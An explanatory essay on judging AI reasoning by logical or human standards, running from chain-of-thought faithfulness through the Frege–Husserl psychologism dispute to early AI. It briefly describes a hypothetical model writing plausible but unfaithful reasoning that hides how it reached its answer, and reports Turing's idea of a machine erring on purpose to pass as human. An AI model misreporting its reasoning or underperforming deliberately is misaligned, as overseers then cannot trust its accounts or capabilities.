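# Should AI reasoning be judged by logic or by how people reason?

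## What is being judged, and by which standards

AI systems often write out reasoning before they answer a question. A reader can judge that reasoning by the rules of logic or by comparing it with the inferences people actually draw. Logic is a normative standard, a rule for how one ought to reason, while agreement with what people in fact infer is a descriptive standard. The two differ often enough for the choice to matter, because people regularly accept logically invalid arguments and infer more from ordinary sentences than logically follows.

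Philosophers argued about the underlying question between 1843 and 1914, in a dispute over psychologism, the view that the laws of logic are, or rest on, facts about how minds work. The German logician Gottlob Frege strongly opposed this view. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Normative Status of Logic*, he classed logic with ethics as a normative science.

### Entailment and inference

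An argument is valid when its premises entail its conclusion, meaning that the conclusion must be true if the premises are. It is sound when it is valid and its premises are true. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Validity and Soundness* gives an example of an argument that is valid but not sound: all toasters are made of gold, everything made of gold is a time-travel device, and so all toasters are time-travel devices. The conclusion would have to be true if the premises were, but the premises are false.

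An invalid argument can have a true conclusion. Every sentence in this argument was true during John Paul II's papacy: "All popes live in the Vatican. John Paul II lives in the Vatican. Therefore, John Paul II is a pope." But the same form can lead from true premises to a false conclusion: "All basketballs are round. The Earth is round. Therefore, the Earth is a basketball."

Now take an argument that an engineer might make at two in the morning. If the server is down, the page fails to load. The page fails to load. So the server is down. Both premises could be true while the server runs perfectly and a network cable has come loose, so the argument is invalid. Logicians call the form affirming the consequent, because the second premise affirms the "then" part of the conditional. Three other arguments start from the same conditional:

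- Modus ponens: the server is down, so the page fails. Valid.
- Modus tollens: the page loads, so the server is not down. Valid.
- Denying the antecedent: the server is not down, so the page loads. Invalid, again because of the cable.

Entailment is a relation between statements that holds whether or not anybody thinks about them. Inference is the act or process of moving from some beliefs or statements to another. The philosopher Gilbert Harman emphasized this difference, arguing that logic describes fixed relations among propositions, while a theory of reasoning concerns how people should change their minds. Someone who notices that her beliefs entail an absurdity may do better to drop one of those beliefs than to accept the absurdity, and philosophers still dispute how far logic bears on what anyone should believe. In practice, a checker can assess an argument from the page alone, but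 an inference also has a history, because someone or something made it on some basis.

### Models that write out their reasoning

A language model is a neural network, a program with a very large number of adjustable numerical weights. Its developers train it to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a text. To generate text, it computes a probability for every possible next token, appends a likely one and repeats this with the longer text, as Millière and Buckner (2026) explain in *The Philosophy of Language Models*.

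A chain of thought is the text that a language model writes before its answer. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives an example for a riddle about something dark that starts high up, goes through a grinder and ends up drowned. The model tries a pencil, coffee beans and a candle before it settles on a coffee bean, while a model without a chain of thought answers "sugar cube".

Reinforcement learning trains a model by scoring its outputs and adjusting its weights to make high-scoring outputs more likely. For mathematics and code, the score can come from an automatic check of the answer. Another common method bases the score on human preferences.

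A reasoning model is a language model trained, usually by reinforcement learning, to write a long chain of thought before answering. These models consistently outperform ordinary ones on reasoning tasks, and they can solve problems with interdependent steps that don't fit into a single pass through the network.

A proof assistant is a program that checks every step of a proof written in a formal language. One of them, Lean, relies on a small trusted kernel. Its chief architect, de Moura (2026), gives an example in *Lean*: Alexeev and Mixon settled a $1,000 prize problem of the mathematician Paul Erdős and had ChatGPT write the Lean proof.

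A proof assistant is software that applies the logical standard. It would accept the toaster conclusion from the toaster premises and reject the engineer's argument, regardless of how convincing a human reader finds either one.

Whether a language model infers anything depends on what counts as inference, and Millière and Buckner describe accounts ranging from demanding to undemanding. On the philosopher Paul Boghossian's account, a transition counts as an inference only if the reasoner takes the premises to justify the conclusion. If language models have no beliefs, accounts this demanding rule them out. Undemanding accounts allow for inference by animals without language, and require only that a model's internal transitions follow general, structure-sensitive procedures rather than replay memorised pairs of inputs and outputs. Much of the comparison between logic and human reasoning doesn't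 require settling this question, because the engineer's argument is invalid no matter who or what wrote it. However, claims about how a model reached its answer do require some view of the process.

### Five demands on a piece of reasoning

One can judge a chain of thought by whether its answer is right, whether its steps are valid, whether it matches what people infer, whether it matches what people would endorse on reflection, and whether it describes what produced the answer. Meeting one of these standards does not guarantee meeting another.

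The final answer is the easiest thing to check and the most common measure of reasoning. In *Measuring AI Reasoning*, Nwadike, Iklassov and colleagues (2026) object that published claims about reasoning ability often rest on the share of correct final answers, which a model can reach without reasoning. One of their examples is a test question about the name of the fallacy of treating missing evidence as proof. A model that has seen the answer, "appeal to ignorance", in training need only recall it. Likewise, if the server really is down, the engineer's answer is right however she reached it. On hard problems, correct answers can often come with invalid arguments. Lee and Hockenmaier (2025), in their survey *Evaluating Step-by-step Reasoning Traces*, cite a finding that invalid chains of thought with correct answers reached 51.8% on one set of olympiad-level mathematics problems.

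Under the strict definition of validity in Lee and Hockenmaier's survey, a step is valid if the earlier steps entail it. Some researchers require only that a step not contradict the earlier ones. The engineer would pass this much weaker test, since "the server is down" contradicts neither of her premises. Nwadike and colleagues ask that each step be correct under the rules of its domain and consistent with the other steps and the conclusion. Where possible, they want this checked mechanically, such as by redoing the arithmetic, rather than judged by whether the text looks right.

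*Logical subspace in LLMs* (2026) applies the strict standard. Each test item gives a model two premises and a conclusion, and the model judges whether the conclusion follows. The items cover all four conditional forms, with rules of the type "if A then B" and "if A then not B". There are 2,680 items for each combination of rule type and validity. The answer key marks every instance of affirming the consequent as invalid.

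A model that answered as most experimental participants do would score poorly against that key. *A Meta-Analysis of Conditional Reasoning* (Ragni, Dames and Johnson-Laird, 2019) pools 39 experiments with 2,378 participants and examines which of the four forms each person accepted. The most common pattern, at 42.3%, was to accept all four. Two other patterns that include affirming the consequent, the engineer's form of argument, account for 7.8% and 6.3%, so at least 56.4% accepted that form. Only 18.3% accepted exactly the two valid forms. The percentages exclude people who failed modus ponens, whom the researchers regarded as not having reasoned. The experiments also used abstract sentences, so the results are only a rough guide to how people talk about servers.

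These people may not have made a mistake. If "if" means "if and only if", as it often does in ordinary speech, all four forms are valid. *Tracing the ongoing emergence of human-like reasoning in Large Language Models* (Morosi, Pantelidou and colleagues, 2026) uses the example "If you mow the lawn, I'll give you 50$". People who hear this promise typically conclude that they will get nothing if they don't mow the lawn, although the truth table for "if" in logic leaves that open. Under the descriptive human standard, a model gets credit for drawing the same conclusion.

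The same standard applies to what readers take away from AI-written text. *Logical Soundness is not a Reliable Criterion for Neurosymbolic Fact-Checking with LLMs* (2026) argues that a logically sound conclusion can still mislead, because people who hear "A or B" usually take B to be a real possibility. For example, "the server is down" logically implies "the server is down or someone has stolen the database", but an incident report containing the second sentence would cause a lot of alarm.

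Reflective endorsement is agreement with the inferences people would accept after careful thought, which may differ from those they make at first. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites a related idea from William Taschek, an interpreter of Frege, that acknowledging the authority of logic is partly a matter of being able to recognise logical mistakes, including one's own, when one is sincere, reflective and perhaps prompted. An engineer who is told that loose cables can also stop the page from loading may withdraw her inference. Or she may reply that nothing else ever stops the page on this network, which shows that she meant "if and only if" when she said "if". Reflective endorsement is harder to measure than a first response because the researcher has to decide when prompting becomes teaching.

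A chain of thought is faithful if it correctly describes what produced the answer, and plausible if people find it convincing. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (2020) separates the two and warns that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) holds that the information that matters should travel from the prompt through the chain of thought to the answer. In an unfaithful case, it goes directly from the prompt to the answer, and the chain of thought no longer represents the computation.

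Suppose that a model learns of the crash from the server's error log in its prompt, then writes the engineer's three sentences as its reasoning. The answer is right and many readers would accept the reasoning, but the text is unfaithful because the model didn't reach its answer that way. If the model had instead reached its answer by affirming the consequent, the text would be faithful but still invalid. This is why Nwadike and colleagues want researchers to measure both faithfulness and validity. Researchers test for faithfulness mainly by altering the text and seeing whether the answer changes. However, Lee and Hockenmaier found that the word is most often used for text that is logically consistent with the question and the earlier steps, and such text may reveal nothing about how the model got its answer.

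### Proof or best guess

Deductive logic is only one normative standard. Probability theory also lays down how one ought to reason, and its verdict on the engineer's argument is kinder. Say that before looking at the page she puts the chance that the server is down at 10%. The page is certain to fail if the server is down, and it fails 5% of the time if the server is up. Out of 1,000 such nights the server is down on 100, and the page fails on all of them. On the other 900 nights the page fails 45 times. That makes 145 failures, and the server is down in 100 of them. Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, expresses the same sum:

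P(down | page fails) = (1 × 0.10) / (1 × 0.10 + 0.05 × 0.90) = 0.10 / (0.10 + 0.045) ≈ 0.69

The failed page raises her confidence from 10% to about 69%, but the form of the argument doesn't determine that figure. Had she started from 1%, the same failure would raise her confidence only to about 17%. If she starts from 10% and the page never fails for any other reason, her confidence rises to 100%, which corresponds to the "if and only if" reading. Bayesian Spectacles' *Is Polya's Fundamental Principle Fundamentally Flawed?* draws on the mathematician George Polya to make the general point that affirming the consequent is a fallacy in deduction but a guide in learning from experience.

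Logic and probability are consistent in this case. *Uncertain deduction and conditional reasoning* (Evans, Thompson and Over, 2015) describes a probabilistic version of validity that makes the relation between them exact. The uncertainty of a statement is one minus its probability. An inference is probabilistically valid if the uncertainty of its conclusion can never exceed the sum of its premises' uncertainties, whatever coherent probabilities one assigns.

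If the premises of a modus ponens argument have probabilities of 0.8 and 0.9, their uncertainties of 0.2 and 0.1 add up to 0.3, so the conclusion must have a probability of at least 0.7. The engineer is certain of both her premises, so their uncertainties add up to zero, yet her conclusion has an uncertainty of 0.31. Her argument therefore fails the probabilistic test as well as the classical one. Bayes' rule adds a measure of how far to believe a conclusion that the premises do not guarantee, but to use it she had to bring in two figures, the 10% and the 5%, that are not in the argument. Even then, the calculation supports "the server is probably down", not the unqualified statement she made.

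The task determines which verdict applies. In a logic exam or a Lean proof, the engineer is wrong. But when the engineer is on call and has to decide where to look first for the cause of a broken page, a 69% probability is a good reason to start with the server.

Instructions also change people's answers in experiments. Evans and colleagues describe the traditional method, in which participants must assume the premises and decide what necessarily follows, and a looser one that drops the assumption and sometimes lets people express degrees of confidence. Many participants reject even modus ponens when they doubt the conditional, for instance that if more nuclear power plants are built, the environment will be safer. They are more likely to accept the inference when strictly instructed to assume the premises. Evans and colleagues favour probability as the standard for most everyday and scientific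 inference, because such inference mostly starts from beliefs that people hold with more or less confidence. Even so, evaluators still need to say which task they have set. If they show a language model the server argument and ask only "Is this reasoning correct?", both "no" and "probably" are defensible replies.

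## 1843 to 1914: whether the laws of logic are laws of the mind

The engineer's argument is invalid by the rules of logic, yet more than half of the participants in the pooled experiments accepted arguments of the same form. Anyone who uses those rules to judge the participants wrong needs to explain what gives the rules their authority. John Stuart Mill, the English philosopher whose *System of Logic* appeared in 1843, gave an account with conflicting implications, and both sides in the later German dispute over psychologism drew on him.

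Mill divided logic into a science of reasoning and an art founded on that science. The science studies mental processes and discovers their laws by ordinary experiment, and the art consists of rules for reasoning well. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Psychologism* (2007) shows that Mill's texts differ on how much the art depends on the science. In one passage, psychology only analyses what happens when people reason, and the rules are a separate matter. In another, nobody can frame good rules without first understanding the mental process. In 1865 Mill went further and described logic as a branch of psychology whose theoretical grounds, including whatever justifies its rules, are "wholly borrowed from Psychology". That claim is psychologism by almost anyone's definition, although the philosopher John Skorupski reads it more mildly, as advice to write rules that will help real inquirers.

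Mill's account of what makes an inference good, however, does not depend on the mind. He wrote that an argument is valid if the truth of its premises makes the truth of its conclusion inevitable. He also held that propositions are about things, not our ideas of things, so someone who says that gold is heavy is talking about gold. On this account, the engineer's argument is bad because of how servers and cables work, regardless of what happens in her mind.

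Mill then went back to psychology for the most basic laws. He took the law of non-contradiction (a statement and its denial cannot both be true) to be an early generalisation from the observation that belief and disbelief are mental states that exclude each other. But that observation is about believers. If a psychologist found people who believed a statement in one setting and its denial in another without noticing the clash, we would have to correct the generalisation about minds, but the statement and its denial still could not both be true. David Godden, a philosopher who reassessed Mill's texts in 2005, calls Mill's position "fractured".

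### Five arguments for making logic part of psychology

The dispute was fiercest in the German-speaking countries between 1890 and 1914. Critics there singled out five arguments as psychologistic. People quarrelled at the time over who really held them, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy considers these attributions reasonable:

| Held by | Premises | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Theodor Lipps, Gerardus Heymans | Psychology is the study of all laws of thought. Logic is the study of some of them. | Logic is part of psychology. |
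| Wilhelm Wundt | Disciplines that lay down norms must rest on sciences that describe and explain. Logic lays down norms for thinking, and only psychology describes thinking. | Logic must rest on psychology. |
| Wilhelm Jerusalem, Christoph Sigwart | Logic is the theory of judgments, concepts and inferences. These are mental entities, and all mental entities belong to psychology. | Logic is part of psychology. |
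| Theodor Elsenhans | The touchstone of logical truth is a feeling of self-evidence. That feeling is a mental experience. | Logic is about a mental experience, and so part of psychology. |
| Benno Erdmann | We cannot conceive of a different logic. The limits of what we can conceive are limits of our minds. | Logic is relative to the human species, whose thinking psychology studies. |

The argument from judgments depends on two meanings of "judgment." The word can mean someone's act of judging, which happens in a particular mind at a particular time, or what the person judges to be so. If two people judge that seven is prime, there are two acts and one content. The acts belong to psychology, but entailment holds between contents, and the argument gives no reason to think that contents are mental too. Edmund Husserl, the German-language philosopher and best-known critic of psychologism, added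 that the same reasoning would turn mathematics into psychology, since adding and counting are also mental acts.

Wundt's argument is harder to dismiss, because norms often do rest on facts. A manual that says how thick a beam should be rests on mechanics, though not on the psychology of the builders who follow it. Husserl accepted that rules for thinking need a descriptive theory beneath them, but he denied that the theory had to be about thinking, and Frege had already proposed another subject for it.

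### Frege on being true and being taken to be true

Frege set out his main case in the foreword to *Basic Laws of Arithmetic* (1893). He began with the phrase "laws of thought", on which Lipps and Heymans's argument depended. A law can describe what happens, as a law of physics does, or prescribe what someone should do, as a moral law does. Frege observed that every descriptive law also yields a prescription, because people ought to think in line with what is true. If it is a law that unsupported stones fall, one ought to judge that this unsupported stone will fall. Geometry and physics therefore yield prescriptions in the same way as logic.

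Frege classed logic with ethics as a normative science, but in his account the laws of logic first describe what is true, and they guide thinking only because thinkers aim at truth. Evnine, in *Frege on the Relations between Logic and Thought*, cites Frege's remark that logic has to do with the word "true" much as physics has to do with "heavy" and "warm". It is therefore a mistake to sum up Frege's case as the complaint that psychologists derive an "ought" from an "is", because he also derived one, from what is true rather than from how people think.

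Psychological laws are descriptive too, so the psychological logician can also turn them into prescriptions. Frege objects that these are the wrong prescriptions. A psychological law gives the conditions under which people take something to be true, so the only advice that follows from it is to conform to current habits of thinking, and nobody can use that advice to find out whether the habits are any good.

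Frege's example was the principle of identity, which he took to mean that every object is identical with itself. He wrote that the psychological logician has to take it to mean that people in 1893 find it impossible to acknowledge an object as different from itself. Evnine thinks the date is unfair, since a chemist whose evidence stops at a certain year still claims without qualification that gold is malleable. Frege's point holds without the date, because a statement about what people can acknowledge differs from one about objects, even if both are true.

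The engineer's case illustrates the gap. A law of taking-to-be-true would state that more than half of experimental participants accept affirming the consequent, and perhaps the conditions under which that share rises or falls. However exact the law became, a loose cable could still stop the page from loading while the server ran. Frege accused Erdmann of closing the gap by identifying truth with general agreement. He replied that truths are "boundary stones set in an eternal foundation", which our thought can overflow but not move.

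Erdmann had also suggested that the laws of logic are necessary only for human beings as they now are. Frege asked what we should say if we met beings whose laws of thought contradicted ours. The psychological logician can only report that they have their laws and we have ours. Frege would say that they suffered from a previously unknown kind of madness, because if they hold that a statement is true and we hold that it isn't, describing the two kinds of mind does not settle who is right.

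Frege conceded that he could not prove his most basic laws, since a logician justifies one law by deriving it from others and the derivations stop at some point. Even if human nature forces us to accept these basic laws, Frege thought, that would be a fact about human nature and would not justify them. His example of the imagined beings therefore shows that a difference in psychology is no reason to call both sides right, but it does not show that our logic is right.

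Two objections bear on Frege's move from truths to prescriptions. Richard Kroner, a neo-Kantian, raised one in 1909 against Husserl, who also based the norms of logic on a descriptive theory. Kroner argued that Husserl had the order backwards. "If you want to ride well, you ought to control the horse" does depend on a fact about riding, but "A warrior ought to be courageous" does not depend on the fact that good warriors are courageous, because that supposed fact only repeats the norm. Kroner thought the highest norm of logic, that a reasoner ought to think what is true, was of this second kind. He may well be right that no description of truth can by itself oblige anyone to seek it. But a reasoner who follows his norm must still find out what is true, and Kroner, like Frege, does not measure truth by human agreement.

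Evnine raises the other objection, that valid reasoning leads to truth only if it starts from truth. The toaster argument shows how far from truth it can otherwise lead. It is more accurate to say that logic is about preserving truth. Evnine suggests that Frege overlooked this because he counted something as an inference only if its premises were known truths. With this correction, Frege's account supports a narrower prescription against moving from premises to a conclusion that could be false while they are true. Harman later questioned whether even that tells anyone what to believe, by separating logic from the theory of reasoning.

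### Husserl's arguments and the charge of begging the question

Frege reviewed Husserl's first book in 1894 and accused him of psychologism. By 1900 Husserl had turned against psychologism, and he opened his *Logical Investigations* with a long attack on it that readers discussed far more widely than anything by Frege. Critics replied at once, and many objected that he had assumed what he needed to prove.

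Husserl argued that psychological laws are vague, while the rules of logic are exact. Modus ponens always holds, not just "usually" or "under favourable conditions". He concluded that the rules of logic do not come from psychology, because exact rules cannot come from vague laws. In 1910 Moritz Schlick, later the leader of the Vienna Circle of scientifically minded philosophers, argued instead that some psychological laws are exact, because inferences and judgments plainly result from psychological processes and some of them follow exact rules. The philosopher Jerrold Katz repeated the point in 1981. Schlick's argument shows that the vagueness of most psychology doesn't settle whether psychologism is true, though it doesn't prove psychologism either.

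Husserl's argument from induction faces a similar problem. People establish laws of nature by generalising from experience, and the results are at best probable. Logical laws, according to Husserl, are certain, and we know them by insight, without such evidence. Heymans denied this. In 1905 he wrote that all we can say for now about non-contradiction is that "probably all human beings reject contradiction". He thought we feel surer of it than of other psychological laws because we test it every hour of our lives. This is a decent explanation of the feeling, but by his own wording, those tests confirm only that people reject contradictions. The law of non-contradiction is that contradictions are not true, and repeated testing of people does not close Frege's gap between the two.

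Husserl also argued against Heymans from mistakes. If the laws of the syllogism (an argument such as "all As are Bs, all Bs are Cs, so all As are Cs") were laws of human thinking, nobody would ever commit a fallacy. Heymans answered that people who seem to commit fallacies have misunderstood the premises and reason correctly from what they took them to mean. The same defence applies to anyone who hears "if" as "if and only if" and then accepts all four conditional forms. Evnine offers the psychologistic side a more general reply, that every empirical theory idealises. A feather's slow fall, for example, doesn't refute a law of falling bodies that ignores air resistance. Both replies are fair, so the existence of fallacies doesn't refute psychologism. But the psychologistic logician now needs some way to tell which inferences show the law and which are distorted by other factors, and counting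 what people accept will not provide it.

Husserl's most ambitious argument was that every form of psychologism makes truth relative to a species, and that such relativism is absurd. The same judgment would be true for human beings and false for some other species, which he thought the meaning of "true" ruled out. Paul Natorp pointed out in 1901 that a sceptic would deny that the meaning of "true" rules this out. In 1977 Jack Meiland explained that there is no contradiction if "true" always means "true for some species", because a judgment can then be true for one species and false for another, just as an act can be legal in one country and illegal in another.

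The relativist position is therefore consistent, but it is hard to give an interesting example of it. Jerusalem, who defended it in 1905, said that two species with entirely different constitutions would share no judgments. In that case the other species doesn't deny our laws of logic, because it can't even consider them. If it can consider one of our laws and reject it, we again face Frege's question about who is right.

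Erdmann was more careful than his critics allowed. In 1907 he explained that he had no reason to expect a different logic and was defending only its possibility. His reasons were that human thinking developed from simpler forms, that nobody can show the development is over, and that we know how we think only from experience. Husserl and Meiland both found it unclear how Erdmann could think that another logic is possible if our logic marks the limits of what we can think. In 1978 Remmel Nunn suggested an answer by comparing people to a computer with a systematic formal mistake in its design. The computer can never find the mistake, because it uses its built-in rules to look for errors and the mistake is one of those rules. We can understand the computer's situation from outside, and by analogy we can suppose that we are in the same situation.

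Some of Husserl's opponents also attacked the idea that truths exist whether or not anyone thinks them. Sigwart replied that only assertions and opinions can be true, and that these need a thinker. In his view, the planets moved as they do long before Newton, but there was no true sentence about the law of gravity for anyone to know until Newton formulated it. The dispute is partly about words, since Sigwart agreed that the facts were there all along and that Newton's law, once formulated, was also true of the past. That is enough for validity, because whether the premises could be true and the conclusion false depends on how things could be, and Sigwart did not make that depend on thinkers.

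The dispute was also about university posts. Experimental psychologists worked in philosophy departments, and *Psychologism, History of* (Kusch) reports that they held one full professorship in philosophy in 1873 and ten of the 44 in 1913. Critics accused more than 130 philosophers of psychologism. In 1913, 107 philosophers signed a petition demanding that no more philosophy chairs go to experimentalists, according to *Psychologism And Its History Revalued* (Mulligan, 1995). The First World War ended the quarrel, partly because attacks on colleagues had become unseemly. Later philosophers treated Frege and Husserl as the winners, and few reexamined the dispute for much of the twentieth century, but this is weak evidence that the two men's arguments were good.

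### Later defences

In the 1960s, the American philosopher W. V. O. Quine openly called for a return to psychologism. Mulligan notes that Quine's essay "Epistemology Naturalized" originally had the subtitle "The Case for Psychologism". He had already argued in "Two Dogmas of Empiricism" (1951) that we test our beliefs against experience together, as a web, and that "no statement is immune to revision". Physicists had proposed giving up the law of the excluded middle (either a statement or its denial is true) to simplify quantum mechanics, and Quine saw no difference in principle between that change and Einstein's replacement of Newton's physics.

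Quine agreed with Mill that logic must be tested against experience, but he did not treat logic as a description of belief and disbelief, as Mill sometimes did. A physicist who gives up the law of excluded middle does so because of how electrons behave, not because of what people believe. So someone can accept everything Quine wrote about the web of belief and still agree with Frege that being true differs from being taken to be true. Quine's view does threaten the certainty that Husserl claimed for logic. Logicians have since built many rival systems, including dialetheic ones, in which some contradictions are true, and neither Frege nor Husserl left a procedure for choosing among them.

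In *Rationality and Logic*, Hanna (2006) agrees with Frege and Husserl that psychologism is false but says they never proved it. They object that it makes logic contingent, relative, tied to a particular subject matter and dependent on experience. Hanna replies that these objections describe psychologism and refute it only for readers who already believe logic has none of these features. He offers a different argument against any view on which the facts of logic follow necessarily from natural facts. Natural facts could have been otherwise, he reasons, so on such a view logic might not have existed. In that case, the relation of following necessarily, which the view relies on, would not have existed either.

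Hanna's argument is weak where it moves from contingent facts to a contingent logic. The fact that it is raining is contingent, and "it is raining or it is not raining" follows from it, but that statement would also be true on a dry day. Hanna needs a reason to think that logic could fail if nature changed, and a defender of psychologism who wants logic to be the same in every possible world does not have to accept that it could.

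Hanna holds that rational animals have an inborn faculty containing a basic "protologic", from which they construct every logical system, classical or not. On this view, logic depends on rational animals but does not reduce to empirical facts about them, and Hanna accepts the word "psychologism" for it only in a loose sense. He also rejects Platonism, the view that logic describes abstract objects outside space and time, because he thinks it leaves no link between those objects and human minds. Frege is often read as a Platonist, but his distinction between truth and agreement does not require abstract objects. Mulligan points to Polish logicians who rejected both psychologism and ideal entities.

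If a protologic exists, people would be a good source of information about it. But it would be a shared capacity, and people's actual reasoning might fall well short of it. Hanna treats human reasoning errors as support for his view, because he thinks only a logical animal would care about having committed a fallacy.

Jeff Pelletier, Renée Elio and Philip Hanson returned to the question in *Is Logic all in our Heads?* (2008). They define psychologism modestly, as the view that some important aspects of a field rely on facts of human psychology, and find three ways to apply it to logic. The first identifies logic with a description of how people actually reason. The second holds that whatever we discover about logic depends on the mental machinery we use to discover it, which the world has shaped. The third identifies logic with what an ideal thinker would take it to be. They object that "universality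 is not normativity", meaning that even if everyone reasoned in the same way, a description of that way would not show that anyone ought to reason like that. Melis quotes this objection and tries to answer it in *The normativity of logic in a psychologistic framework* (2021).

Melis proposes several ways to get from how people reason to how they should reason. One starts from the philosopher Nelson Goodman, who held that we justify rules of inference by their fit with the inferences we accept, and justify inferences by their fit with the rules. When the two conflict, we amend whichever we are less willing to keep. This is close to reflective endorsement. Another treats logic as a tool of communication, which works only if people standardise it. Standardisation explains why it is useful for speakers to mean the same thing by "if", but not why they shouldn't standardise on affirming the consequent.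 The obvious explanation is that they would then often reach false conclusions.

The ideal thinker is a more promising standard, since such a thinker could correct the majority. But if the thinker is ideal because it reasons validly, then validity explains the ideal, and psychology plays no part in the explanation. If it is ideal because it is patient, undistracted and has a good memory, then its verdicts are evidence about validity, perhaps very strong evidence, but it could still be wrong.

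### Carroll's regress and the adoption problem

In 1895 Lewis Carroll, who wrote *Alice's Adventures in Wonderland* and taught mathematics at Oxford, published a short dialogue called "What the Tortoise Said to Achilles". It begins with an argument from Euclid that things equal to the same thing are equal to each other, and the two sides of this triangle are equal to the same thing, so the two sides are equal to each other. The Tortoise accepts both premises but not the conclusion. Achilles replies that if the premises are true, the conclusion must be true. The Tortoise accepts this too and has Achilles write it down as a third premise, but he still doesn't draw the conclusion. Achilles then adds a fourth premise, that if the first three are true, the conclusion must be true. The same thing keeps happening, and months later Achilles is still writing down premises.

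The original argument was already valid with two premises, so adding more was unnecessary. The Tortoise still has to infer the conclusion from the premises, and adding another statement cannot replace that inference. Stating a rule of inference is therefore different from following it. In the proof assistant Lean, for example, a user can prove that if P is true and P implies Q, then Q is true, but Lean can check that proof, and every later use of it, only because its kernel's code already carries out steps of this kind.

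The logician Saul Kripke turned the point against Quine in 1974, and Boyd (2022) traces the idea directly to Carroll's dialogue. Suppose a man does not see that "this raven is black" follows from "all ravens are black". We tell him that every universal statement implies each of its instances. But this is itself a universal statement, so to apply it to ravens he would have to draw an instance from it, which he cannot do. *Changing Our Logic* (Devitt and Roberts 2023) quotes the philosopher Romina Padró's formulation of the resulting "adoption problem", which says that certain basic logical principles cannot be adopted. This is a problem for Quine because revising logic, as he describes it, looks like adopting one hypothesis in place of another.

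Boghossian and Wright (2024), in *Kripke, Quine, the ‘Adoption Problem’ and the Empirical Conception of Logic*, find a gap in the argument, which assumes that we follow a rule by inferring from it what to do. A chess player, for example, might check the conditions for castling and conclude that it is allowed. If we always followed rules this way, and if every inference involved following a rule, each inference would require another one before it and nobody could infer anything. Some rules must therefore guide us more directly. A tennis player who has decided to come to the net on first serves and stay back on second serves can do so without working it out at every point. A new rule of inference might guide a reasoner in the same way.

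Boghossian and Wright then raise a different problem that doesn't depend on this assumption. In their example, a man called Harry has some grasp of "all" but doesn't infer instances from statements that use it. Any statement of the missing rule will contain "all" or an equivalent. Harry can understand the statement only in his own sense of the word, which doesn't license the new inferences. If it did, he would be discovering a commitment he already had rather than adopting a new rule. They conclude that Quine's claim of empirical revisability cannot hold for all of logic. Cohnitz and Nicolai (2021) think Quine can accept this, because reasoners may need some basic skills that nobody can adopt and still be able to revise their logic rationally once they have those skills.

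Neither outcome revives psychologism. The adoption problem shows that a reasoner must be disposed to make certain inferences before stated rules are of any use, but not that this disposition makes the inferences valid. The man with the ravens would be missing a valid inference even if everyone he knew missed it too.

It also leaves developers free to change how a machine infers. Boghossian and Wright accept that a community could come to infer in a new way through some cause other than reading a rule, and training on examples looks like such a cause. Putting a definition of modus ponens into a prompt is closer to Kripke's case. If a language model reasons better afterwards, either it could already follow the rule or the text caused the improvement in some way other than by instructing it.

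### What the dispute settles for judging a machine

If Frege is right, human agreement cannot define correct reasoning. Scoring a model by how often it gives the majority's answer measures its resemblance to people, which may be worth measuring, but a high score does not make the model's arguments valid. Most of Frege's opponents would have to agree. Erdmann took the laws of logic to be limits on what people can think, and Heymans explained away ordinary fallacies as misunderstandings. Neither offers a reason to treat the most common answer on a reasoning test as the right one. Of the views in the dispute, only the simplest kind of psychologism, which identifies logic with how people in fact perform, makes the majority's answer correct, and it has no good reply to the objection that people may all reason in a way they should not.

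Agreement can still be evidence. Evnine reads Frege as holding that thought cannot exist unless it conforms at least partly to logic. If that is so, the inferences on which nearly everyone agrees are unlikely to all be wrong. How strong the evidence is depends on how the agreement came about. Several mathematicians who check a proof by different routes and all accept it are unlikely to have made the same mistake, but if most participants in an experiment accept affirming the consequent, they may well share one mistake, or one reading of "if". Logicians can be wrong too. Bertrand Russell discovered a contradiction in Frege's own system of logic, which showed that Frege had accepted something false.

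Psychology also has a legitimate role before anyone judges validity, because facts about how people use words help establish what an argument says. A logician who marks the engineer wrong without asking whether she meant "if and only if" may have assessed a different argument from hers. Once the meaning is fixed, whether the argument is valid no longer depends on who is asking. It may depend on which logic the evaluator has chosen, since classical and rival systems disagree about some arguments, and Frege's case against psychologism doesn't establish which to use.

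The validity of an argument also doesn't depend on what produced it. Machines may differ from us more than any species Erdmann had in mind, but a model that systematically draws false conclusions from true premises does not therefore have its own logic. Whether its internal process should count as intelligent is a separate question, and the philosopher Ned Block later used the same word, "psychologism", in a different sense when discussing it.

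Nunn's faulty computer has a practical counterpart in an AI model that checks its own argument. The model may miss a mistake because it checks with the same dispositions that produced it, and a second copy of the model will probably agree with the first. A person or a proof assistant is a better check to the extent that its errors differ from the model's.

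## 1950 to 1987: programs that imitate people and programs that prove theorems

Once there were computers to program, researchers had to decide whether a machine should reason like a person or reason correctly. The English mathematician Alan Turing chose to compare machines with people. In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950), he asked whether machines can think, but thought it absurd to settle the question with an opinion poll on how people use the words "machine" and "think". He proposed a game instead, in which an interrogator exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine, both out of sight, and has to say which is which. Turing predicted that in about fifty years an average interrogator would have no more than a 70% chance of identifying the machine correctly after five minutes of questions.

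A machine passes the test by answering as a person would, and Turing saw that this can conflict with answering correctly. In his sample exchange, the interrogator asks for the sum of 34957 and 70764 and, after about 30 seconds, gets the answer 105621, which is wrong by 100. Turing also considered the objection that a machine's accuracy at arithmetic would give it away, and he replied that a machine programmed for the game would make mistakes on purpose. By the same standard, a machine that reads the engineer's argument about the server should respond as a typical person would, even if that means accepting an invalid argument.

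Turing also considered the objection that a machine might fail the test because it thinks very differently from us. He called the objection strong, but said it need not trouble us if some machine does pass. Failing is therefore poor evidence of bad reasoning. Ned Block argued in 1981 that passing is not enough to show intelligence either. He imagined a machine that stores a sensible reply for every possible conversation up to a certain length and passes by looking up what to type next, without working anything out. Block used "psychologism" for the view that whether behaviour is intelligent depends on the internal process behind it, which is a different view from the one Frege attacked.

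### Programs built to solve problems as people do

Allen Newell, Cliff Shaw and Herbert Simon, at the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, wanted a program whose process resembled human thinking. Their first such program, the Logic Theorist, looked for proofs of theorems in *Principia Mathematica*, Alfred North Whitehead and Bertrand Russell's attempt to derive mathematics from logic. In *The Logic Theory Machine*, Newell and Simon (1956) contrasted it with the systematic algorithms that computers usually ran. It relied on heuristics, rules of thumb that often help but don't guarantee success, similar to those that observers had seen people use.

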